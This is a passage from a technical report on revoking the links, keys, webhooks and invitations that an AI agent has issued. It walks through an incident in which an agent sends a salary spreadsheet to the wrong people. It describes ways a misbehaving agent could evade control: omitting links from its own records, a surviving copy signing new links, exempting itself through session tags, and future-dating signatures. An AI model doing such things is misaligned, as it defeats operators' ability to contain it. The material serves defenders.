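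Some links are created outside any tool call that mentions sharing. Tigris's upload tool creates a link every time, so searching the records for "share" will miss those links. In AWS's sample document generator, the agent's record ends before a separate function creates the download link. Length limits can also cut links out of the records. GitHub has a preview feature that streams Copilot requests and responses to an enterprise's own systems, but it trims each one to fit within 1 MB. It marks the trimmed records, so the operator knows which ones may be missing a link.

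The platform should write these records where the agent can't change them. The agent's own list is useful when a project ends normally, but an agent that has been sending files to the wrong people may also have left those links off the list.

A complete record is dangerous if it contains working links, because everyone who can read it can use them, including any company that stores or analyses the firm's logs. AWS treats the signature as a temporary credential and removes it from the URLs in S3's and CloudTrail's logs. It advises others to do the same, and notes that programs and company proxies (servers that inspect employees' web traffic) commonly log full URLs. The signature is the only part of a presigned URL that is secret in itself. Without it, the entry still shows the file, the signing key and the expiry, which is what the operator needs.

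AWS may not redact every copy of a link's signature in its access logs. In WithSecure's sample log, the signature is masked in the entry for the download but appears in full in the entry for favicon.ico, which includes the address of the page the browser came from. That link also needed a session token, which is masked in both entries, though WithSecure doesn't say whether AWS or the article's author masked it. A link signed with a permanent key has no such token, so an entry like this would give anyone reading the log everything they need to use the link. The sample dates from March 2023, and an operator can check for the same fault by opening a test link in a browser and reading the log.

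For a share link, the inventory can store the document's ID and the permission's ID, which are enough to find the permission and delete it. Removing the signature doesn't work for these links because the address itself is the secret.

### How often links leak

Even a complete list of the people the agent sent links to would leave out some holders. Georgiev and Shmatikov showed in *Gone in Six Characters* (2016) that strangers could find shared files by guessing links. At the time, OneDrive offered shortened links whose variable part had only six characters, allowing about 57 billion combinations. The researchers tried 100 million random combinations on the same shortening service, and 42% led to a real page. Of these, 19,524 led to OneDrive files or folders, and about 7% of the folders they found let a visitor add or change files. Microsoft has since removed the shortening option, but an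 agent that passes a long, unguessable link through a public shortener may recreate the problem.

Security software can also publish links. Positive Security's *urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (2022) investigated urlscan.io, a service that opens web addresses to check them for fraud. Companies connect it to their email to check incoming links automatically, and anyone can search the scans marked public. On the day the researchers looked, the site showed 124,000 public scans from the previous 24 hours. They found shared Google Drive documents, Dropbox transfers, SharePoint invitations, password-reset pages and more than 7,000 Discord invitations.

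To learn where the links came from, the researchers emailed people whose addresses had appeared in earlier scans and put a unique test link in each message.

| Group | Emails sent | Test links that became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People found through several kinds of leaked link | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| People found through leaked unsubscribe links | 24 | 12 (50%) |

In the first group, most of the nine links became public almost immediately after the email was sent. The researchers chose people whose links had already leaked, so these rates don't apply to ordinary recipients, but they show that one badly configured mail filter can repeatedly publish links without its owner noticing. One employer traced the fault to an automated security procedure it was still developing. In another case, a bug in a popular integration made scans public regardless of what its users had chosen.

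urlscan.io responded by deleting results that matched the researchers' searches, making the privacy setting more prominent and letting companies cap how public their scans can be. Those changes reduce the risk on one site, and the underlying practice of opening every emailed link continues. It affects the operator's logs as well, since a download seconds after the agent's email may come from a scanner and not the client. Each scan also stores a screenshot and the page's contents, so cancelling the link later doesn't remove what the scanner copied.

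Search engines have exposed share links on a larger scale. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. Users had ticked a box that made the conversations discoverable, though apparently not all of them understood what it meant. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. The following month, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in search results. Users had pressed a share button that didn't warn them that search engines could list the page. Neither count comes with the total number of shared conversations, so the fraction exposed can't be calculated from them.

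An operator can look for an agent's links by searching Google and urlscan.io for the firm's bucket names, document addresses and invitation codes. Wiz found the shared access signature (SAS) that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's data through a similar search of public code. The operator needs to cancel an exposed link through the service that issued it, because removing the link from search results doesn't stop it working for anyone who has already copied it.

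## In what order should an agent's capabilities be cancelled?

An operator who distrusts an agent should first stop it from issuing anything new and then block access to the most sensitive files. Next, the operator should end sessions, revoke keys, delete stored records, remove people who accepted invitations, and test every known capability. Starting with the links wastes effort, because a surviving copy of the agent can replace them. If a project has simply ended, the operator should send clients replacement links before cancelling the old ones, and can leave some links to expire.

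### One agent, cut off at 10:00

Suppose the consultancy discovers at 10:00 on Monday 1 June that its agent has been sending files to the wrong people. It stops the agent's process and blocks new access tokens. At 09:30, the agent had issued six capabilities:

- an S3 URL with a stated lifetime of seven days, signed in a one-hour role session that began at 09:15
- a three-day Google URL to a spreadsheet of salaries, signed through signBlob as link-signer
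- a 30-day Azure SAS, which the agent signed with the storage account's key
- a Google Drive link open to anyone
- an incoming webhook for one of the firm's Slack channels
- an invitation to the firm's Slack workspace, which an outside contractor accepted at 09:45

The table shows when each one ends if the firm does nothing more.

| Capability | Stated expiry | Actual end | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
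| S3 URL | Monday 8 June, 09:30 | Monday 1 June, 10:15 | The role session expires |
| Google URL | Thursday 4 June, 09:30 | Between 21:30 on Monday and 09:30 on Thursday | Google may withdraw the signing key after 12 hours |
| Azure SAS | Wednesday 1 July, 09:30 | Wednesday 1 July, 09:30 | The account key doesn't depend on the agent |
| Drive link | None | No set end | Drive stores the permission with the file |
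| Slack webhook | None | No set end | Slack stores the webhook with the app |
| Slack membership | None | No set end | The contractor now has an account |

The stated lifetimes are a poor guide to which URL to cancel first. The seven-day URL stops working 15 minutes after the cut-off, while the three-day URL could outlast it by almost three days. Google Cloud guarantees only the first 12 hours of the three-day URL, but it may work for longer, so the firm should plan for it to work until Thursday.

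### What a surviving copy could still issue

Blocking new tokens doesn't affect the credentials the agent already has. If a second copy of the agent is running, or someone has stolen its credentials, the danger differs by provider.

On AWS, the copy can sign S3 URLs until 10:15, but none of them will work after the session ends.

The copy has more time to act on Google Cloud. Google says that nobody can revoke a service account's access tokens, which last up to 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. A token the agent obtained at 09:30 could therefore work until 10:30. At 10:29, the copy could use signBlob to sign another link that would work until at least 22:29.

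On Azure, the copy has the storage account's key, which doesn't expire. It could sign a new link next year.

### Stop new issuance

At 10:05, the firm closes all three routes. On Google, it removes report-agent's right to sign as link-signer, so a live token can no longer produce links. On AWS, it removes the agent's right to assume the role. On Azure, it disallows Shared Key authorisation for the storage account, which should stop the agent from using the key and end the 30-day SAS. The invoicing program uses the same key, so invoicing stops too.

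If the firm had instead revoked the role's sessions first, at 10:02, a copy could have started a new session at 10:03 and signed links that worked until 11:03. The firm could then have repaired the mistake by removing the right to assume the role and revoking sessions again, which, according to AWS, updates the time in the policy. Programs that had recovered from the first revocation would have lost their sessions a second time.

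Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes two ways to stop agents that have a Microsoft identity, which are disabling a single agent and applying policies that block whole categories of agents. The policies suit a firm that doesn't yet know which agent is at fault, but they also stop agents that aren't. They may miss older agents, because some early versions of Microsoft's tools registered agents as ordinary applications.

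Microsoft recommends running these policies in "report-only" mode before enforcing them, to see what they would block. The firm should do this trial before an incident occurs, because during one an agent could go on issuing links while the firm studies the report.

### Block access to the most sensitive files

The salary spreadsheet is the most sensitive file. At 10:10, the firm removes link-signer's access to the bucket that contains it, and the Google URL should stop working within minutes. Every other link that link-signer signed for that bucket stops working too, including links that other agents sent to the right people.

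The firm accepts this because one change at the bucket also stops links it hasn't found. It can search for those later without leaving the salaries exposed.

Google also lets an administrator write a deny policy, which blocks an account's access without deleting the account or its records. To stop the URL from working, the policy has to name link-signer, not just report-agent.

On S3, the firm could refuse presigned URLs whose signatures are more than 15 minutes old. At 10:10, the agent's URL is 40 minutes old, so S3 would reject it. According to AWS, download links from the S3 web console last five minutes, so employees could still download files there. Other programs' older links would fail unless the firm tagged the accounts that sign them as exempt. An administrator can apply the limit to one bucket or to a whole organisation. The limit would end the agent's URL only five minutes before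 it expires, so the firm makes no change on S3.

If the Drive link had led to the salaries, the firm should have deleted the link's permission at this point too, because the sensitivity of a file matters more than the type of link.

### End sessions and keys

By 10:20, the S3 URL has expired, so revoking the role's sessions would have no effect on that link but would interrupt every program that uses the role.

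The firm still has to regenerate both of the Azure storage account's keys and give a new one to the invoicing program before it allows Shared Key authorisation again. Otherwise, the agent's SAS would start working again.

The firm also replaces any other keys the agent could read. For a compromised service-account key, Google Cloud recommends creating a new key, deploying it everywhere the old one was used, disabling the old key to check that nothing fails, and then deleting it. An operator who suspects someone is currently using the old key should disable it first and accept the outage.

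Editing permissions can also affect accounts unrelated to the agent. On AWS, several users and roles can share one policy, so AWS tells administrators to check what else a policy is attached to before changing it. Attaching a separate denial to the agent's role avoids the problem.

### Delete stored records, then remove members

At 10:30, the firm deletes the Drive permission, removes the Slack app that owns the webhook, and cancels any unused invitations. These changes take longer because the firm has to find each record. They also cut off everyone who relied on the open Drive link to reach the file, and break any other program that posted through the Slack app.

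Before deleting a record, the firm should copy its ID, creator and creation date. It will need these details to work out what the agent did, and the service may not keep them.

At 10:40, the firm deactivates the contractor's Slack account. It cancels invitations first because the contractor could use a working link to rejoin under another email address. The contractor may have been doing legitimate work, so somebody who knows the project should confirm the removal unless the workspace contains sensitive material. The firm should also check what the contractor did after 09:45, because removing the account won't necessarily cancel any file shares or integrations they set up.

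### Test every known capability

At 10:45, the firm tests all six capabilities from a computer outside its network, without logging in. It opens the three storage links and the Drive link, posts a harmless message to the webhook, and checks the Slack member list. An upload link would need more care, because a successful test could replace the file.

Testing can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in the settings. For example, the firm may have removed link-signer's role on the bucket but overlooked a broader role that also grants access. The firm repeats the tests for several minutes, and again whenever it restores an account, permission or setting.

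The table shows the result. The times are illustrative, and some changes may take a few minutes longer.

| Capability | End with no further steps | End with these steps | What ended it | What else that broke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 URL | 10:15 | 10:15 | The session's expiry | Nothing |
| Google URL | 21:30 on Monday to 09:30 on Thursday | About 10:10 | Removing link-signer's access to the bucket | Its other links to that bucket |
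| Azure SAS | 1 July | About 10:05 | Disallowing Shared Key authorisation | Invoicing, and every other link signed with an account key |
| Drive link | No set end | 10:30 | Deleting the permission | Access for everyone else using the open link |
| Slack webhook | No set end | 10:30 | Removing the app | The app's other functions |
| Slack membership | No set end | 10:40 | Deactivating the account | The contractor's legitimate work |

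None of these steps recalls a copy that someone has already downloaded. Anyone with the link to the salary spreadsheet had 40 minutes to save it, and access logs can show whether anyone did, but only if the firm had turned them on. If a file contains passwords or keys, the firm can replace them to make the copy less useful. It can't do that with salaries, so it should treat the file as disclosed and tell the people affected. Messages already posted through the webhook also remain in the channel, and staff may still act on them.

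### When waiting is better

Waiting makes sense when a link will expire soon, its file isn't very sensitive, and cancelling it would interrupt other work. The S3 URL meets all three conditions. Revoking the role's sessions at 10:05 would have disabled the URL at most ten minutes early, which doesn't justify interrupting other programs.

The choice is different if the agent has done nothing wrong and its project has ended. The recipient of the Google URL is then a client who needs the file. The firm should remove report-agent's right to sign, so that it can't make new links, but leave the existing link active. It should also offer the client a replacement in case the link fails before Thursday.

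The Azure SAS can also stay active for a while, but the firm should eventually replace the account key because the agent has had it. The firm can move the invoicing program to the second key, send the client a new link, and regenerate the old key the next day.

The Drive link, the webhook and the membership do not expire. If the firm wants to keep any of them, it should name an employee responsible for it and set a date to review it.

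### What published guidance covers

AWS's guide to presigned URLs explains how to block links that are already in circulation and what else each method affects. It covers only AWS's own links, so it would have helped the consultancy with one of its six capabilities.

Google Cloud's instructions for compromised credentials don't mention signed URLs. An operator who follows them for a service account disables the account, replaces its keys, takes away token-generation rights from anyone who shouldn't have them, and waits at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account. The wait gives stolen tokens time to expire.

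An hour's suspension is too short for the consultancy. If the firm disabled report-agent at 10:00 and re-enabled it at 11:00, the salary link would work throughout, because link-signer signed it. If the firm disabled link-signer instead, the link would probably stop working at 10:00 and start again at 11:00. The firm has to block link-signer's access to the bucket until Thursday, when the last link it signed expires.

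Google's advice on investigating afterwards is more relevant. Google tells operators to search for everything the compromised account did, including actions it took through other accounts, and for keys and accounts created during the incident. That search could uncover the call to signBlob if the firm had enabled the necessary logs, but an operator would still have to realise that the call may have produced a working link.

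Microsoft's guidance on disabling agents warns of side effects, such as failures in other Microsoft products and more help desk calls, but doesn't discuss share links or SASs that an agent has already issued.

Public guidance on agents is more general. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It tells organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent, and to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that standard, emailing an open link to the salary spreadsheet should require human approval, because the firm can cancel the link but can't take back a file that someone has already downloaded.

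The agencies also say that agents should delegate authority only with approval, "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". If this rule applied to links, the consultancy would have had an expiry date for the Drive link and a record of who received it. But the guidance doesn't mention signed URLs, share links or webhooks, so a reader could apply the rule only to agents that delegate to other agents. The guidance also recommends being able to roll an agent back to an earlier, reliable version, but this wouldn't cancel anything the faulty version had issued.

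The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, is meant for security staff with no special knowledge of AI. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, Microsoft's incident playbook includes searches that list active agents and find those that people can use without logging in. It also says that exposed credentials need attention even if nobody appears to have used them. A leaked link should get the same attention, since it still works even if nobody has used it.

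*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), a presentation by the head of AWS's customer incident response team, gives the most relevant advice on the order of cancellation. Saul warns that organisations often improvise during an incident and can do more damage than the attacker. He recommends working out beforehand how to contain each part of an AI system, how each option would affect the business, and who can accept those effects. His list of things to record covers service accounts, keys, tokens and other credentials, but not the links an agent makes with them.

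His method works for links if the firm adds them to the list. In the entry for the Azure SAS, the firm might write that disallowing Shared Key authorisation stops invoicing until someone installs a new key, and that the finance director or a named deputy can approve this. The firm should also name someone with the technical rights to make the change. On Google, for instance, creating a deny policy requires an organisation-level role, which the person on duty at 10:00 on a Monday may not have.

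## Can capabilities be made to end with the agent?

A capability can end with its agent if every request to use it depends on something the operator switches off at the cut-off. This could be the agent's signing identity, its status in a database, or a fresh approval that the firm stops giving. Each option has a drawback for the firm or its clients, and can also end links the firm wants to keep, such as a link to a finished report.

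| Design | What the link depends on | When it stops after a cut-off | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identity with short sessions | The agent's own credentials | When the firm denies the identity access, or when the session ends | Links can't outlast the session |
| Age limit | The date in the signature | Within the limit, such as 15 minutes | Other programs' longer links fail too |
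| Forwarding service | The agent's status in the firm's database | At the next request | Another server that must stay up |
| Macaroon with an approval condition | A recent approval from the firm | When the last approval expires | Clients and servers need extra software |
| Named recipient | The recipient's identity | Keeps working for that recipient until it expires | The recipient needs an account |

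### Give each agent its own identity

A firm can cut off one agent's Google Cloud links without affecting another's if each agent has its own signing account. Separate roles on S3 or separate Entra identities on Azure have the same effect. A tool server that signs S3 links for several agents can use a different role for each.

AWS advises security engineers to focus on services like that tool server. A presigned URL never grants more access than its signer has, so an agent that signs with its own credentials can share only access it already has. A service that signs on the agent's behalf may have much wider access than the agent.

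The firm can go further and start a new session for each task, with credentials that can read only the file in question. The link then stops working when the session ends, even if nobody notices a problem, and a session can be as short as 15 minutes. But each session requires a call to AWS's credential service, which adds a delay, and the service limits how many calls a customer can make. An agent working an eight-hour day would need 32 sessions of 15 minutes instead of one of eight hours, and a hundred such agents would need 3,200.

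Short sessions work for transfers an agent makes for itself, but not for links it emails to a client who opens them the next morning. Separate identities help in both cases. They make it easier to trace share links to the agent, but they don't end those links.

### Limit the age of a signature

S3 can refuse a presigned URL once its signature reaches a certain age, whatever expiry the agent wrote into it. An administrator adds a rule that denies any request whose s3:signatureAge is greater than 900000. The value is in milliseconds, so the limit is 15 minutes. By the earliest-failure rule, a link then stops working at

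*T* = min(*d* + *e*, *d* + *a*, *c*)

where *d* is the date in the signature, *e* the stated lifetime, *a* the age limit and *c* the time when the credentials expire. If an agent signs a seven-day link at 10:00 in a session that ends at 11:00, the link stops at 10:15. The limit can shorten a link's life but can't extend it.

AWS says that a limit below 60 seconds isn't practical. A slow connection or a slightly wrong clock would make S3 refuse legitimate requests.

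The limit also depends on the signer dating links honestly, because S3 calculates a link's age from X-Amz-Date. An agent with a permanent key could get around the limit by signing 96 links with future dates, 15 minutes apart, giving someone access for a whole day. Temporary credentials largely prevent this, as they do for other future-dated links.

The tag that exempts a program, called long-presigned-allowed in AWS's example, can be attached to the program's role or passed when it starts a session. The firm has to control who sets session tags, because an agent that chooses its own could exempt itself.

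An age limit works on links that nobody has recorded, which makes it a good backstop. But it would break the consultancy's seven-day link after 15 minutes even if the agent were working normally. To offer a link that lasts a week but can be revoked within a minute, the consultancy needs a service that creates a new signature each time the client clicks.

### Put a service between the link and the file

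With a forwarding service, the client's link leads to the firm's own server and not to the storage. When the client opens it:

1. The server reads a random identifier from the link and finds the matching database entry, which lists the file, the issuer and the expiry.
2. It checks that the link hasn't expired and that the issuer's status is "active".
3. If both checks pass, it either sends the file itself or, like the small function that one developer put in front of S3, redirects the browser to a fresh presigned URL. In this example, the URL lasts 60 seconds.

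When the operator changes the agent's status to "disabled", every link the agent issued through the service fails at its next use, while other agents' links keep working. agent-paste.sh runs a small version of this for agents that publish web pages. Its server checks the expiry and a list of blocked pages before it sends anything.

In 1974, David Redell worked out how an operating system could revoke capabilities, which in such systems are protected references to files and other objects. Programs copied these references freely, so an owner couldn't expect to find every copy. In Redell's design, the owner gave other programs a reference to an intermediary that held the real one. The owner could later weaken or destroy the intermediary's reference, and every copy lost the same rights at once. If several people passed access along a chain, each could add an intermediary, and the last program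 had only the rights that every step allowed.

Redell also found that if the owner reuses an intermediary for a different object, anyone with an old reference can reach the new object. Azure's stored access policies have the same fault. A forwarding service should therefore never reuse an identifier.

Mark S. Miller, a participant in Karp's discussion, points out that a holder keeps permanent access to the intermediary even after losing access to the resource behind it. On the web, this means the firm has to keep its domain name. If the name lapses, its next owner could serve a fake login page at the old links.

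The service adds one request and one database lookup to each download. Few people would notice the delay when downloading a large file, but a program that fetches thousands of small files might slow down considerably.

Traffic matters more if the server sends the files itself. If 500 clients each download a 200 MB report, 100 GB passes through the firm's server. AWS says avoiding this load is a core reason developers use presigned URLs. The storage logs also record the server's network address instead of each client's, so the firm has to keep its own log of visitors. Redirecting the browser to the 60-second URL avoids both problems, but the URL can keep working for up to a minute after the cut-off, and a download that has already started can continue longer.

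A forwarding service also makes links less reliable. If the storage and the forwarding service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the link works 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime rises from about 8.8 hours a year to about 17.5.

The firm has to decide whether the server should allow or refuse requests when it can't reach its database. If the server allows them, an outage restores access that had been cut off, and if it refuses them, an outage blocks every client. Caching the database's recent answers on the server helps, but keeping an answer for five minutes delays a cut-off by up to five minutes.

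Karp notes that some systems don't need an intermediary, because the owner can revoke a single permission directly at the resource. S3 has no command to revoke a single presigned URL, so a firm that wants to cancel links one by one needs its own server. The server is effective only if the agent has no other way to share files. An agent that keeps a signing key or the right to create open Drive links can bypass it.

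### Require a fresh approval

A link can also contain a condition that somebody else must confirm. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that works this way. Its holder can add conditions before passing it on but can't remove any.

The token gets this property from a chain of HMAC values. In the paper's example, a storage service has a secret key *K* and creates a macaroon with a random identifier *n*. The service, and later the holder, then add a condition at a time:

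*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation == read")

The first value allows access to all the stored data, the second only to pieces 100 to 500, and the third only to reading those pieces. Each value is the key used to compute the next, and the macaroon contains only the last value. Someone with *s*₂ can compute *s*₃ to add a further condition, but can't work backwards to *s*₁ and remove the read-only restriction. The service knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that nobody has changed a condition.

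A third-party condition requires proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using one to check for revocation instead of relying on a fixed expiry. For the consultancy, it could work like this:

1. The storage server creates a macaroon for the agent with the condition "report-agent is active". The condition includes a new random key, *R*, in two encrypted copies, one for the firm's status service and one for the storage server.
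2. The agent adds conditions that allow only reading report.pdf, and sends the macaroon to the client as a link.
3. When the client opens the link, software in the browser sends the first encrypted copy to the status service.
4. The status service recovers *R*, checks that the agent is active, and returns an approval that lasts five minutes. The approval is itself a macaroon, whose chain starts from *R*.
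5. The browser ties the approval to the original macaroon, so that no other service can reuse it, and sends both to the storage server. The server recovers *R* from its own copy and checks both chains.

If the firm disables the agent at 10:00, the status service stops issuing approvals. A client who got one at 09:58 can use it until 10:03. Access can continue after the agent is disabled for at most the lifetime of one approval, even if the link itself has no expiry.

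The storage server must add the status condition before the agent receives the macaroon, because a misbehaving agent could leave the condition out. Once the condition is in the chain, every narrower link the agent makes will contain it.

Checking an HMAC macaroon requires the original key, and anyone who knows that key can also change the conditions, so only the service that created the macaroon can check it. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without this limit. They also say macaroons avoid the delay and traffic of a forwarding service, since requests go straight to the storage.

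That advantage disappears if the storage can't check macaroons. The signed URLs of S3, Google Cloud and Azure don't carry such conditions, so the consultancy would have to put its own server in front of the files. It would then have the drawbacks of a forwarding service and would also have to keep a status service running. A database of links is simpler for most firms. Macaroons make more sense for a storage company that wants agents to create narrower links without contacting it each time.

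### Restrict the recipient

Azure can now limit a user delegation SAS to one recipient. Microsoft released this user-bound SAS as a public preview in February 2026 (ellievail, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*, 2026). The agent writes the recipient's Entra identity into the link, and the recipient must sign in to Entra to use it. The usual seven-day limit still applies. If the recipient belongs to another organisation, an administrator must first turn on a setting for the storage account.

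Such a link is no longer a bearer capability. If Dana at the client's company forwards hers to a colleague, the colleague can't open the file. A copy of the link in a log or search engine is also useless to strangers.

But the restriction applies to Dana, not to the agent. If the consultancy disables only the agent, Dana's link probably keeps working until it expires, like any other user delegation SAS. If Dana's employer disables her account, she loses access once her current sign-in expires, even though the agent is still running. If the agent named the wrong recipient, the restriction does not stop that person from opening the file.

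The feature also makes links somewhat less convenient, because Dana has to look up two identifiers for her account and send them to the consultancy before the agent can create the link. ellievail recommends that applications pass the links to each other automatically or through a secure store, which suggests that the feature suits connected programs better than emailed reports.

The result is different when the agent itself holds the capability. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tokens that name the agent allowed to use them. A service can require the agent to prove that it controls that identity, so someone who steals the token can't use it. If the service also refuses disabled identities, disabling the agent's identity would stop it from using its tokens, but a client could still use a link the agent had already sent.

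### What proposals for AI agents would cancel

Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 would end permissions in a cascade when an operator revokes an agent. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that several dozen drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, now deal with some part of agent identity or delegation. Sweeney's own proposal is an individual draft that no working group has adopted.

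In Sweeney's design, a server keeps the user's passwords and access tokens in a vault. The agent receives a separate token that lists what it may do, such as read files in one Google Drive folder up to ten times. To act, the agent asks the server, which makes the request with the stored credential and returns only the response. The agent's token should last 15 minutes and can't last more than an hour. When the user revokes it, the server must reject it within one second and any tokens derived from it within five.

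These times don't apply to links that other services store. Suppose the agent asks the server to share report.pdf with anyone who has the link. The server passes the request to Google, which stores the permission. If the user revokes the agent a minute later, all its tokens stop working within five seconds, but the Drive link still works. The draft's revocation rules cover only delegation tokens.

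The same gap weakens Sweeney's claim that a compromised agent has no credentials to steal because the server never shows it any. When an agent requests a signed URL or a new webhook, the response is itself a bearer capability, which the agent can copy anywhere.

The server could still help an operator limit and track share links. A token that allows only reading and listing files can't create a share link. The server also keeps a log of the agent's requests that the agent can't alter. If the log recorded the identifiers of new links, it would be a good inventory of them.

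Other proposals improve the cascade itself:

- *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes chains of tokens in which each agent passes on narrower rights than it received. The service checks every step for revocation each time someone uses a token, and never relies on an earlier check. This avoids the delay caused by caches like Azure's, but adds work to each request.
- In *xChk* (2026), deleting an agent also revokes the agents below it and their API keys. Like System R, the system can do this because it stores who created whom.
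- *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an earlier scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. An agent's credentials lapse unless the agent above it regularly proves that it is still running. A surviving copy of a misbehaving agent might keep sending that proof, so an operator who distrusts the agent should control the proof directly.
- *VERA* (2026) cancels a single grant between two agents and leaves an agent active if it has another valid source of authority.

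*VERA* also covers simultaneous revocations. If a report agent and an invoicing agent both authorise a translation agent, revoking only one grant leaves the translation agent active, but revoking both must stop it. A system that worked out the effect of each revocation separately and then combined the results would wrongly leave the translation agent running.

All four schemes work only if the service recognises their tokens or keys. Google doesn't check them when someone opens a Drive link, and neither does Slack when a message arrives at a webhook.

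Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, come closest to solving this. They note that webhooks, queued jobs, timers and derived credentials, among other things, can preserve an agent's authority after its token is gone. Their protocol first stops the central system from issuing anything new under the old authority. Each outside service then sets its own barrier, after which it refuses requests that rely on that authority. The service also accounts for any such requests it accepted earlier.

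The protocol reports that the old authority has ended, that it is still active, or that there isn't enough evidence to say. If a service offers no reliable query, barrier, expiry or final receipt, the protocol can't conclude that the old authority has ended there, however long it waits. Operators could adopt this rule without the rest of the protocol. For example, after someone revokes a Slack app's token, an incident log should record the app's webhook as "unknown" until a test shows whether it still accepts messages.

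Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a simulated service, not a real provider. In three runs that only cancelled the task or retired the central authority, the service still accepted work the agent had scheduled earlier. It rejected that work in four runs with a barrier, including one after a restart and one in which an old process tried to continue. All 17 test cases gave the expected result. This is good evidence that cancellation alone isn't enough and that the barriers work as designed, but it doesn't show that Google or Slack could provide them. Each provider would need an adapter that finds and closes the agent's links.

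### When links should outlive the agent

Ending every link along with the agent would be a mistake when a project finishes, and also when the firm replaces its report agent with a newer model. Clients shouldn't lose access to their reports because of a change they can't see.

The problem gets worse as agents become shorter-lived. Sweeney recommends that each agent create a new key for every session, and that the server invalidate the agent's tokens when the agent stops. This is sensible for the agent's own access. But if the same rule applied to delivered files, and an agent finished a report in ten minutes, the link would often stop working before the client had read the email.

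*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats an agent as a "non-human employee" that needs a structured departure. The firm removes the agent from every access list, then transfers or shuts down the resources it owned. The paper distinguishes this from revoking a session, which can leave the agent's registration in place.

In Karp's discussion, Rob Meijer described a form of revocation that suits such a transfer. When an owner revokes someone's access, the permissions that person gave to others pass to the owner, who decides which to keep. Karp accepted that this method has its uses, but replied that owners rarely know who received those permissions, so cancelling all of them is usually the only practical choice. A firm with a good inventory of its agent's links, however, knows who received them.

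Matt Rice raised another objection to making everything revocable. He compared some grants to an irrevocable trust, which is valuable because the giver can't take the money back. He wasn't sure software needs an equivalent, but a client might reasonably want a copy the consultancy can't withdraw. Sending the file would meet that need better than a permanent link, which would leave access to the firm's storage open.

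When the agent creates a link that should outlast the agent, the firm can name an employee as the link's owner. A forwarding service can store the owner alongside the issuer, and the operator then chooses which links the cut-off disables.

| Capability | The project has ended | The firm distrusts the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own upload link | Cancel it or let it expire | Cancel it |
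| A client's link to a report | The owner takes it over | Suspend it until the owner has checked the file and recipient |
| A webhook that another team uses | The owner takes it over and replaces its secret | Cancel it and create a new one for the team |

Changing the name in the database isn't enough if the link still depends on the agent's credentials. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue after a cut-off only if it has a separate, current source of authority and passes a new authorisation check. The consultancy's Azure link doesn't meet these conditions, so the client needs a new link from a signer the firm intends to keep.

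A transfer also creates work for the employee. An agent may issue hundreds of links a month, and an owner who approves them all without looking leaves the wrong recipients with access. Links without a named owner should expire by default, and owners should have to renew theirs by a set date. When an owner leaves the firm, their links need a new owner before anybody deletes their account.
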